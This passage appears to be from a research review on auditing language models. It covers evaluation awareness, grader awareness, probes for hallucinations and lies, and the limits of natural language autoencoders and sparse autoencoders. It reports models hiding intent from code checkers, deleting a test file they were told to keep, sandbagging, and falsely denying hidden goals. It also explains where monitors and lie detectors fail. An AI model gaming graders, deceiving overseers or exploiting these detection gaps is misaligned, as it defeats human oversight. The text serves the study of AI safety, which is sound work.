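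The vectors may also affect other traits. Anthropic cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that the test-versus-conversation vector also affects how friendly and conversational a model is, and its own experiments confirmed this. The vector for behaving differently when observed has a similar problem, since its prompts describe a deceptive agent as well as an observed one. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still noted a concern in its reasoning but then went ahead or didn't mention it to the user. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may help the model act on concerns more than it helps the model notice them. But the vector could also have produced this pattern by directly weakening the model's caution.

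Researchers can test the method more strictly on a model they have trained to behave differently during tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it was being tested and to leave them out in real use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering made the model behave as it would in real use even when the cue was present. They had computed the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing which behavior they had trained into it.

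This is stronger evidence that steering can undo a model's response to being tested, because the researchers knew what the model should do once it stopped treating the situation as a test. But the behavior, adding type hints, was harmless, and the researchers had tied it to an explicit cue. A production model may infer from many small details that it is being tested, and nobody knows how it would behave if it didn't.

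Awareness of being tested may also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes probing and steering experiments on open models and notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks nothing real is at stake. An earlier version, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports a significant effect on safety that differed between models, so a developer can't assume that its tests underestimate the danger by a fixed amount.

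In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic said it remained fairly confident in its tests, partly because suppressing evaluation awareness generally had limited effects. This is only modest reassurance, because the intervention was weak and much of the awareness may have survived it. Anthropic also argued that earlier models had behaved in real use roughly as the tests predicted, but the hacking incidents disclosed later weakened that argument. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

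### Awareness of graders

During training, a model may also recognise that a grader will score its work, and learn to get high scores instead of doing the task well. An auditor then has to ask whether the good behaviour the model learned will last without the grader.

In the Mythos Preview case with the forbidden macros, the model added a false label, a variable called "No_macro_used" that it set to "True" and never used. The model's written output did not mention a grader, but NLA descriptions did, and they called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic did not test whether thinking about a grader had caused the behaviour.

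In another case, the model was told not to modify test files but deleted one that its changes had broken. NLA descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of tokens, including worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The instructions had mentioned a reward, so the model had good reason to expect grading. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the NLA because the references to grading were so frequent, and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the concept.

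For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic measured how common this was in coding exercises used to train another version of the model. It again read 50 tokens per transcript, but had a second grader check the context and separate episodes where the model only knew that the exercise had a grader from those where it tried to exploit the exercise's grader. Digital Applied (2026), in a company blog post about the card, reports awareness in about 24% of episodes in the exercises most open to exploitation, and attempts to exploit the grader in 6%. Anthropic found much less in the other exercises and in real use. Awareness in the most exploitable exercises increased during training, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

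Probes scored higher on the transcripts that the NLA method had flagged, which supported the NLA results. Anthropic then suppressed three grader-related vectors. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct and announce that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell, and the drop was largest when Anthropic suppressed the vector that most specifically described exploiting a grader. The suppression mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little apparent effect on the code, although Anthropic did not measure other effects.

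In a separate experiment, Anthropic made the training prompts look more like real use. The same habits became less common, but the NLA measure of grader awareness fell only modestly, so the model was probably also responding to other features of the prompts. The habits themselves matter little for a release decision, but the results are evidence that training can teach a model to behave differently when it expects a grader. The same could happen with a habit that affects safety.

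### The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2

By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting a single figure for evaluation awareness in its automated behavioural audit. An investigator model with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the tools reveal no awareness in the audited model. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness is unconnected to anything the audited model does. A score of 6 or more means evidence from the tools links the awareness to a specific choice or action.

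Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card in July, so the figure rose 11 percentage points in under four months. Awareness may have really increased, or the tools may work better on the newer model, since how much an NLA reveals depends partly on how well it was trained.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), makes two criticisms of how Anthropic reported this. One is that readers can't tell how common awareness was, because the wording is confusing and the results are incomplete. This complaint is fair, because 43% is only the share of transcripts in which a judge thought that suspicion of a test had influenced a choice. Transcripts with scores from 2 to 5 may also contain awareness, so the share in which the model suspected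 a test could be higher.

The more serious criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The model could score 6 whether it refused a harmful request because it suspected a test or agreed to one because it thought nobody would be hurt. The judge also infers a cause from descriptions of activations, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that such descriptions did not help models predict which changes to a prompt would alter an answer.

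The missing estimate could change how a developer reads the audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the 43% of transcripts where suspicion affects it, and in 3% of the others. The audit would show misbehaviour in about 2.1% of transcripts. If the model would have misbehaved in 3% of all transcripts without the suspicion, the audit has missed almost a third of the misbehaviour. If suspicion has no effect on misbehaviour, the audit has missed none. The 43% figure would be the same in both cases.

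cheema separates awareness from what the post calls evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not a test is suspected. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended values, which allows Claude to say that it suspects a test but tells it to act as if the consequences may be real. An invariant model could recognise every test without making the results less reliable. To show that Mythos 5.2 comes close to this, Anthropic would need to report how its behaviour changes when the suspicion is suppressed or the scenarios are made more realistic, with the results for unrelated control vectors alongside.

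## Predicting wrong or dishonest answers from internal signals

A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test can still give wrong answers. Before release, a developer also wants to know how often this will happen in ordinary use, and whether the model's activations can help predict it. Most researchers who study the second question use probes.

### How researchers build a probe

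Researchers put a large set of questions to the model, and a person or another model marks each answer as right (0) or wrong (1). They record the activation *h* at a chosen layer, often at the last token of the answer. The probe converts its usual score, *w·h* plus a constant *b*, into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong,

*p* = σ(*w·h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* closer to the labels. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, *w* might be (0.8, −0.5) and *b* might be −0.4. An activation *h* = (2, 1) then gives *w·h* + *b* = 0.7, so *p* = 0.67. If the answer was wrong, *p* should have been 1, so the error is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. With a step size of 0.1, training adds 0.1 × 0.33 × (2, 1) to *w* and 0.1 × 0.33 to *b*, which raises *p* to 0.71. After many such steps, the researchers score the probe on questions held out of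 training, usually by AUROC.

Fitting a probe requires labelled answers but not the audited model's training data. Auditors hope that a probe fitted to questions with known answers will also work on other questions, so its score on unfamiliar material matters more than its score on the kind it was fitted to.

### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for the names, dates and citations in each answer and labelled each one as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe on these labels, and a stronger version that also adds small trained adapters to the model. They gave each name, date or citation the highest score among its tokens.

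They compared the probes with checks that need no labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. For semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If nine of ten samples agree, the result is 0.33, and if they split four, three and three, it is 1.09. A higher value suggests that the model is guessing. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC scores were:

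| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics, not used in training | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The result on mathematics is the most surprising, because these solutions contain no invented names or dates to detect. On short trivia answers, simpler checks were sometimes competitive with the linear probe. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty in next-token predictions gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the probe.

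These are good scores, but probes that achieve them would still raise many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe with adapters found 72% of the invented details in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers. If an answer contained 50 names and dates, five of them invented, the probe would flag three or four of the invented ones and four or five of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model stop answering once the probe's score passed a threshold, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

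The labels contain errors too. In a test with 904 planted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as invented. The method looks for invented details, so it can also miss a false statement about how two real people or events are related.

A probe built on one model worked almost as well on text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. This suggests that the probe mostly measures whether a statement looks false to the model reading it, rather than an internal sign that the model writing it was guessing. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies this by running answers through a separate observer model. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that should stick to supplied documents, probes on observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.88 to 0.89, and the best configuration reached 0.92. An outside auditor can do the same with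 any open model and the text of the answers, so success at finding factual errors is a poor argument for giving auditors access to the audited model's activations.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some high detection scores come from badly designed tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put the answer text into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. A probe that scores equally well on HaluEval may have learned only how the wrong answers are phrased.

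On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, two probes trained on labels reached about 0.91, while every method that used no labels was close to chance. One of the two dates from 2023 and reads a single layer, so three years of more elaborate designs added very little. On RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods did significantly better than chance. This conflicts with *Grounding Probes*, which reports results on a test set of 2,700 answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only about 400 answers for training and 100 for testing, so their result is weak evidence that probes can't work on this dataset.

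The same problem affects comparisons with simpler checks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat sampling-based checks by at least 0.37 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and that no sampling method exceeded 0.55. But one of the datasets was TruthfulQA, where the comparison of wording alone reached 0.69 in *PARALLAX*. Semantic entropy also scored well above 0.55 in most of Obeso and colleagues' tests, so the set-up probably explains part of the large margin.

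The simpler checks work better on some subjects than others. In *HalluScan* (2026), semantic entropy reached 0.71 on science questions, but the average for all methods on general questions was 0.55. The share of wrong answers ranged from 2.5% on commonsense questions to 93% on science. A developer would have to try the simpler checks on its own kind of question to tell whether a probe is worth the labelling it requires.

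For some properties, internal access hardly matters. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) estimated the gap in how small classifiers treated two groups of people. Reading the hidden layers reduced the error in the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own model was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can see without internal access.

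### New subjects

Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on medical answers without any medical training examples. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found much weaker transfer between subjects for detectors that read individual neurons. They trained a separate detector on each of six subjects, including law, finance and computer code, and tested it on all six. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.78 on the detector's own subject and 0.56 on the others.

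The difference probably comes from the training examples. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers on many topics, while Vaddi and Vaddi trained each detector on 1,000 questions about one subject. Their six subjects also involved very different tasks, such as judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code. There is no obvious reason to expect a detector of wrong trivia answers to catch mistakes in judging the tone of news. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Developers therefore can't infer much from a probe's published score about how well it will work on a use that its training examples didn't cover.

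### Forecasting a model's rule

A probe scores answers that the model has already given, but before release, evaluators also need to predict how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's internal structure can be used to make such predictions.

Researchers trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up in the right order. The string "(())" passes both rules, and "(()" fails both. The string "))((" passes only the counting rule, and the researchers left all such strings out of training.

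All the models learned to classify the familiar strings almost perfectly, so no test on those strings could tell them apart. On the new strings, some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket.

The researchers then examined each model's attention heads on the familiar strings. In some models, a head consistently separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. These models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. An attention pattern also predicted behaviour in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

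A pattern inside a model can predict that the model will follow a rule without causing it to do so. When the researchers forced all heads in the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with another type followed it *more* often, so that second type had been interfering with the rule it predicted. A developer could still use such a forecast, just as a doctor can use a symptom that doesn't cause the disease. But Li and colleagues could learn what the pattern meant only because they had hundreds of similar models and could see how each one ended up behaving. A developer has one model to release and a handful of predecessors that differ from it in many ways.

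*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability should aim for predictions of this kind, and that developers should use them to write tests for failures their existing tests miss. In one example, a translation model handles gender badly. It might be relying on a person's profession or on gender directly, and both explanations can hold up in repeated experiments. Only testing them on new kinds of input, where their predictions differ, can show which is right. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works on a large model. In the closest test so far, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that descriptions of activations did not help to predict how a changed prompt would change an answer.

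### Why lies are hard to label

Researchers can check a wrong answer against a reference work, but to label a lie they also have to know what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this is the main obstacle to detecting **strategic deception**, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has suitable cases of strategic deception.

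Apparent deception can turn out to be something else. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be carrying out a learned response, much as an opossum plays dead, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.

In another test, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, so it was probably treating the prompt as fiction.

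A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

This last possibility undermines a common way of labelling lies, in which researchers establish a model's belief by asking it several times without pressure, then count any contradiction under pressure as a lie. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest that used this method.

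Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient. Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could rely on the model's written reasoning, but would miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. They could train a belief into the model, but would have to check that the model had adopted it. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also catch strategic ones, but they object that nobody can test this. A developer would want evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's result.

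The paper is more optimistic about agents, because their actions can contradict their words. Anthropic's incident assessment later described such a case, in which the internal research model usually said it would stop if its target were real and then carried on. Anthropic still could not establish whether the model had been insincere.

### Detectors tested on trained-in lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better labels. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief or behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One had learned to believe its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the belief.

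They then tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. The Apollo probe is trained on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?" The third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The researchers set each detector's threshold so it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

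| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still gave trained-in lies higher scores than honest answers fairly often, but a threshold chosen on ordinary requests was almost useless for detecting them. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the tested model's belief.

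Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known earlier result, that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, and fixing it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors could serve as one tool among many in an audit, from a strong hope, that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Their results leave the weak hope plausible but show that detectors are far from achieving the strong one.

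### What lie detectors learn

Goyal and colleagues found a similar drop when probes trained on one kind of prompted lie were tested on others. The average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind used in training, which the model had been instructed to tell, but only 0.67 on new kinds. Access to activations helped on the familiar kind, where training on 100 examples with activations from one hidden layer worked slightly better than training on 3,000 examples without activations. On new kinds of lie, extra training examples usually made the probes slightly worse, which suggests that they were learning details of the training set.

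The probes did worst when a model chose a wrong answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose, scoring close to chance for two models. Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in tests of this type, which may explain part of the poor results.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the things that probes learn in place of honesty. In one test, they asked Llama-3.3-70B for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a false one in the right format, "[11]". On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, which means that they usually rated the false answer as the more honest. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. In most training sets for these probes, honest answers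 and obedient answers are the same ones.

When the researchers added training examples with instructions to answer falsely, their new probe got every such comparison right. It also scored 0.98 at telling true from false statements by a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. The researchers count such a character's false statements as lies because those statements contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Smith and colleagues take a narrower view, under which a model playing a flat-earther may not be deceiving anyone.

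Anthropic has suggested that lie detectors fail on new kinds of lie because researchers train them on lies the model did not write. Results from the strongest recent probes are evidence against this as the main explanation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, nearly all written by people or other models. They tested the probes on eight models, each with a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it did not have. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997.

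A simpler check did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this check and 0.908 for the probe. The check requires output probabilities but no activations, labelled examples or training.

The probes also detected falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat false official positions on political questions, and the probes separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model tested. However, another language model had labeled the answers by reading them, so an auditor with access to such a model could find these falsehoods without a probe.

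The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming, because the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but the labelling problem remains, because when a detector does not flag a suspected lie, researchers still can't be sure whether the detector failed or the model was not lying.

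The eighth model matters most for a release check. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt described the user as a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, perhaps because the model had no goal of promoting Bird Labs to free users. A developer who questioned the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of the deception.

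## Incomplete explanations and sensitivity to method choices

The probe on the Bird Labs model worked or failed depending on who was described as the user in the prompt. Tools that describe activations in words can be just as sensitive to how researchers use them. They also leave out part of what an activation contains, and some of their output is false.

### What a reconstruction leaves out

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic trained for its Claude models explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Variance is a squared quantity, so the unexplained share is larger when measured as a distance. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the squared distance between a typical activation and the mean, so the error is about 55% (√0.3) of that distance.

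A small part of an activation can strongly affect a model's answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the chosen item by changing the activations. When they swapped only the small part of a concept's vector that the J-lens can read, the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector instead, with both changes scaled to the same size. The readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in whole activations.

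An NLA with a high score could still miss this readable part. But the readable part may instead be the easiest for a language model to put into words, in which case the descriptions would preserve it better than the rest. An auditor can't tell from the overall score which is true.

NLA training can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. Suppose the real one points right, and the description establishes only that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to output a single vector. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. In general,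 when the output must also have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

where *μ* is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so *μ* is zero and the lowest error is 2, the same as with no description at all.

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, a variant in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough for the reconstructor to choose right, so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in useful information, while unsupported claims and bad writing increased less than under the usual training.

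### Concepts that a readout can miss

A model may be using a concept even if the word for it is absent from a J-lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. The model continued in the past tense, so it must have represented the tense, but "past" never appeared in the readouts for the passage. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

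With the readable part of its activations suppressed, the model could also write fluently and make many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens might therefore show little sign of a bad habit that takes no deliberate reasoning, such as mild flattery.

The J-lens also identifies only concepts that fit in a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a workaround that uses the text and a first token, such as "black", to propose complete phrases. It then works out a direction for each phrase and compares these directions with the activation, so it can rank only phrases that have been proposed. The method has two built-in checks. One tests whether it can recover single-token concepts left out when it was fitted, and the other tests whether the ranking of a fixed list of phrases changes when the activation does.

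Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have gaps that are harder to predict, because the features they learn depend partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if a close match appeared in the other SAE. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were shared, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE.

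Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no close match in the second SAE. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. An auditor who trains a single SAE and finds no feature for deception has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception.

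The best reply comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Removing features from this unstable tenth did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

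The higher figure probably reflects differences in method as well as in the models. Paulo and Belrose required a match in both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders. Gerasimov and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence of how stable an SAE for a frontier model would be.

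Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they pooled features from several runs, built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. Training for longer was not enough, as about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Pooling could lead an auditor who keeps only the stable features to discard the one that responds to a backdoor trigger. Such a trigger is a rare string of characters. The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and many responded to particular word fragments.

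### False statements in NLA descriptions

Besides leaving an auditor uninformed when it omits a concept, an explanation can mislead them by including a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often false concepts appear by running the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims it could check against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by specificity.

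*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. One description named a real Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention.

The training helps explain why the descriptions get themes right more often than details. A description that names the wrong Korean king can still lead the reconstructor to nearly the right activation, but a description about cookery probably can't. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy for an auditor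 to use to check a single claim.

Repetition is a more practical sign that a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims about the final token were more likely than false ones to have appeared at earlier tokens. This makes sense because the verbalizer describes each activation separately. A fact the model is tracking is available each time, while the verbalizer would have to generate the same false detail repeatedly. But an error with a lasting cause, such as a bias from the summaries used to start training, would also recur.

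All these results concern claims about the text, which a judge can check by reading it. Nobody can directly check whether a model was planning to deceive a user, so the error rate for claims about its thinking could be higher or lower.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gets closer to testing such claims by using cases where behaviour reveals something about the model's state. In one test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question incorrectly, the researchers removed the misleading mark and asked again. A changed answer meant that the mark had influenced the model, and a judge had to infer this from the NLA's description. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the NLA that helped on most other tests did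 not help here. This may be because the activations do not contain the information.

In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the researchers kept the cases in which Qwen made up a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as made up. Auditors want findings like this, but the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare versions of the NLA.

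### Better reconstruction without better descriptions

Independent tests of the NLAs Anthropic released for open models produced worse results than Anthropic's own test on Opus 4.6. Lek and colleagues had one judge compare the claims in each description with the preceding text. Another judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
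|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

"Unsupported" is a broader category than "false". The judge saw only the text up to that point, so it could count a correct guess about what the model expected next as unsupported. Other errors were invented details. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three different names, all wrong. A high error rate doesn't make the descriptions useless, because they still contained enough correct information for the second judge to identify the continuation nearly every time.

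It is less clear whether training makes the errors more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed roughly constant as their Claude NLAs trained. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6%. The difference may come from the models, the length of the descriptions or the judges, and these studies can't separate the three.

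Zhang and Turner also tried starting an NLA from deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, it explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 explained by an NLA with a normal start. However, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible.

The researchers suggest that a few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, it still scored 0.67. If so, much of a good reconstruction score may come from information that an auditor can already see in the transcript.

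*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. Similarly, listeners may know who "the man with the dog" is even if the animal is a fox. A description that lets the reconstructor identify the right activation is therefore not enough for an auditor, who also needs the description to be true.

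Paraphrasing revealed little sign of a private code in Anthropic's NLAs, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would eventually produce one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead tests for such a code by replacing the original reconstructor with an independently trained one. If a phrase helps only the original reconstructor, the information probably isn't in the phrase's ordinary meaning.

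Zhang and Turner's training removed almost all irrelevant material, which counts in the NLAs' favour. They had added praise of ancient Carthage to the starting summaries, but by the end of training only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither praised it.

The other result answers the objection that a verbalizer may only be reconstructing the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing NLAs on twelve fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A verbalizer can't have copied these words from the models' answers, though it could have guessed some of them from the hints.

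Developers can also train directly against false statements. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this by rewarding claims that a judge could verify from the text and penalising claims it could show to be false, for the last 50 rounds of training. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts injected into the activations. Using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The method improves only claims that the judge can check, so it may not make claims about the model's thinking more accurate.

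### Layer, position and wording

In the audit of the reward-pleasing model, an NLA revealed the planted objective at one layer but not at a later one. Mentions of the objective also rose sharply about halfway through the NLA's training and then fell back, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know why.

The best layer to read can also depend on the secret. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B to look for secret words in fine-tuned models. For six words, including "snow" and "flag", it did better when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it was not trained on that layer. The researchers then built an NLA that reads 28 layers at once. It recovered those six words more often and did about as well as the original or better on the other tests. This is a good remedy because the auditor no longer has to guess the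 layer, but the evidence comes from one small model.

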